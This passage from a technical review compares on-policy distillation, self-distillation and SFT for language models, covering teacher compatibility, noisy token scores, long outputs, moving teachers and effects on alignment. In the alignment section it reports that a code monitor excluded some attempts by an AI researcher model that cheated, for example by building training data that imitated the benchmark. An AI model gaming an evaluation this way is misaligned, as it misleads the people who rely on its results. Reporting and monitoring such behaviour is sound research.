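Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, found a similar mismatch. Their student was a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Distilling from an RL-trained version of the same model closed more than 80% of the gap between student and teacher. A 7-billion-parameter teacher from the same family scored slightly higher than the RL-trained one, but the student did not improve at all when it learned from this teacher. When the RL-trained model was instead trained to follow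 its pre-RL version, it lost everything it had gained from RL. Training it to follow the 7-billion-parameter model caused almost the same loss, even though that model scored higher.

They conclude that a teacher must reason in a way that resembles the student's and have abilities the student hasn't already acquired. A benchmark score measures neither. In successful runs, the overlap between the student's and teacher's lists of most likely next tokens grew, from 72% to 91% in one experiment, while in failed runs it barely changed.

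### Starting off-policy

SFT can make an unsuitable teacher usable, which supports the common practice of starting with SFT. Li and colleagues first trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 200,000 answers written by a 4-billion-parameter teacher, then switched to on-policy distillation from the same teacher. This student performed better throughout and trained more stably than one that began with on-policy distillation. Training on the teacher's answers had already made the student's likely tokens similar to the teacher's, so later feedback concerned choices the student faced. The control student received no extra training to match the SFT stage, so part of the advantage may come from more data.

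### Noisy scores

Per-token scores are useful only if they identify real mistakes. In self-distillation, a teacher that is given a worked solution tends to give higher scores to that solution's notation and wording. Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, plotted the teacher's scores for a fully correct attempt and found that almost all of them were negative. The student had reached the answer by a different route, and the training signal pushed it away from valid reasoning.

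Their remedy is a critique that follows the student's own steps. A larger model copies the correct steps word for word, then rewrites the first wrong step and continues from there. The teacher, a copy of the original 1.7-billion-parameter student, reads this critique instead of the solution. Average accuracy was 35.8% with the critique, 30.6% with the solution and 19.7% with GRPO. The test had only 30 problems, and the scores come from each method's best checkpoint, so the exact gaps are uncertain.

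This noise may explain some cases where self-distillation damages reasoning, including Qwen3-8B's three-point drop in mathematics in the table above. Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues found a similar pattern by another method in *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation*. They estimated the update that would most increase the student's chance of success at each point and compared it with distillation's actual update. The two updates agreed much better on incorrect attempts than on correct ones, where the teacher's signal tended to be noise. The best information to show the teacher varied with the task and the student's size.

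*Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?* (2026) questions whether the teacher contributes much. It found that larger teachers gave noisier scores, but removing the noisy scores made little difference to the student. Replacing the teacher's scores with one fixed negative value worked equally well. The paper suggests that most of the benefit comes from making the student's least likely tokens rarer. A version that uses only the model's own uncertainty raised Qwen3-1.7B's score on the 2024 AIME by 35.4 points, 16.8 points more than on-policy distillation did.

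Simple self-distillation also removes unlikely tokens, but by truncating stored samples. If this account is right, some of the gains from on-policy distillation need neither a teacher nor a particular loss. That is hard to square with Li and colleagues' experiments, where changing the teacher made the difference between large gains and none. Perhaps a compatible teacher adds little beyond removing unlikely tokens, while an incompatible one interferes with their removal, but nobody has tested that here.

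### Long outputs and moving teachers

The teacher's guidance becomes less reliable as the student's answer gets longer. Li and colleagues took student answers of more than 16,000 tokens, cut them off at various points and had the teacher continue. The teacher's accuracy was 37 percentage points higher than the student's after 1,000 tokens of student text, but only 2 points higher after 16,000. By then the student had usually followed one line of reasoning so far that the teacher could rarely recover.

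The same limit appeared in training, which worked best when answers were capped at 3,000 or 7,000 tokens and became unstable in its later stages with caps of 10,000 and 15,000. With the 15,000-token cap, uncertainty first rose near the ends of answers, then spread towards the beginning. This weakens the usual argument that on-policy training is best for long outputs because it exposes the student to its own mistakes. After enough of those mistakes, the teacher may no longer be able to correct the answer.

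In self-distillation, the teacher's weights can also change with the student's. After each update, many systems move the teacher a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards the student:

$$\theta_{\text{teacher}} \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{teacher}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{student}}$$

With $\alpha = 0$ the teacher never changes, and with $\alpha = 1$ it is always the latest student. In Hübotter and colleagues' programming experiments, using the latest student as the teacher gave a best score of 36.1%, and training eventually diverged. A frozen teacher reached 48.8%, and a teacher that moved by 1% per update reached 49.3%. Zuin and colleagues found that moving the teacher faster helped up to a point and then hurt, and that this point depended on the task and model. At the fastest rate they tried, 25% per update, Qwen did no better on any task than it had before training, and sometimes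 did worse. They suggest that this explains why other researchers disagree on whether the teacher should move.

### Effects on alignment

Most of these comparisons measure alignment only through instruction following and chat. *Retaining by Doing* included two safety benchmarks in its averages because fine-tuning often weakens safety training. It also tested conversation separately, using AlpacaEval, where Llama 3.1 8B began with a 41.6% win rate against GPT-4. After SFT on a larger model's answers, this fell to 23.5% when the training task was instruction following, 11.6% when it was general knowledge and zero when it was arithmetic. After RL on the same tasks, it stayed between 41% and 43%.

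A method that preserves a model's refusals will also preserve its harmful habits, unless something in the training targets them. New problems can also arise with on-policy sampling, since Abdel Sadek and colleagues produced progressive misalignment with both on-policy and off-policy training, though usually less in the on-policy case.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) measured alignment more directly. It studied methods that Claude Opus 4.8 designed to correct ten kinds of failure. The rules barred training data written by Claude or any larger model, so the target models could not copy a stronger teacher. For every problem, the highest-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark that Claude had not seen. The methods chosen for further tests worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. A code monitor and later checks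 excluded the 2.4% of attempts that involved cheating, such as building training data that imitated the benchmark.

In an early follow-up, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. With about 2,400 examples, that version scored close to the released one on these ten problems. The main results rank complete methods, each with its own data and training objective, so they do not isolate the effect of on-policy sampling. But they show that measured alignment can improve a lot without a stronger model to imitate.

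### Choosing a method

If a suitable teacher model exists, on-policy distillation can need far less computation than further SFT or RL. If there is no such teacher, storing samples has practical advantages, because developers can generate the data once, check it before training and reuse it for several models.

| Need | Off-policy self-training | On-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Access to teacher probabilities | Not needed, since accepted text is enough | Needed for every token the student writes, which rules out many closed models as teachers |
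| Low sampling cost | Sampling happens once per round, and the data are reusable, though hard problems waste many samples | Sampling continues throughout training, but one attempt per prompt can be enough |
| Inspectable data | People and filters can check the whole dataset before training, although some traits leave no visible sign | Text appears during training, so developers have to monitor the run |
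| Little forgetting | Risky with many passes over old samples, and better with new samples each epoch | Often good, but a teacher that has forgotten something can pass on the loss |
| New knowledge or rules | Possible if documents or hints supply it in the sampling prompt | Weak if only the student's sampled tokens get a score, and better with full probabilities or an off-policy start |
| Long outputs | The student sees few examples of recovering from its own mistakes | The student's own mistakes get feedback, but that feedback becomes unreliable late in long answers |
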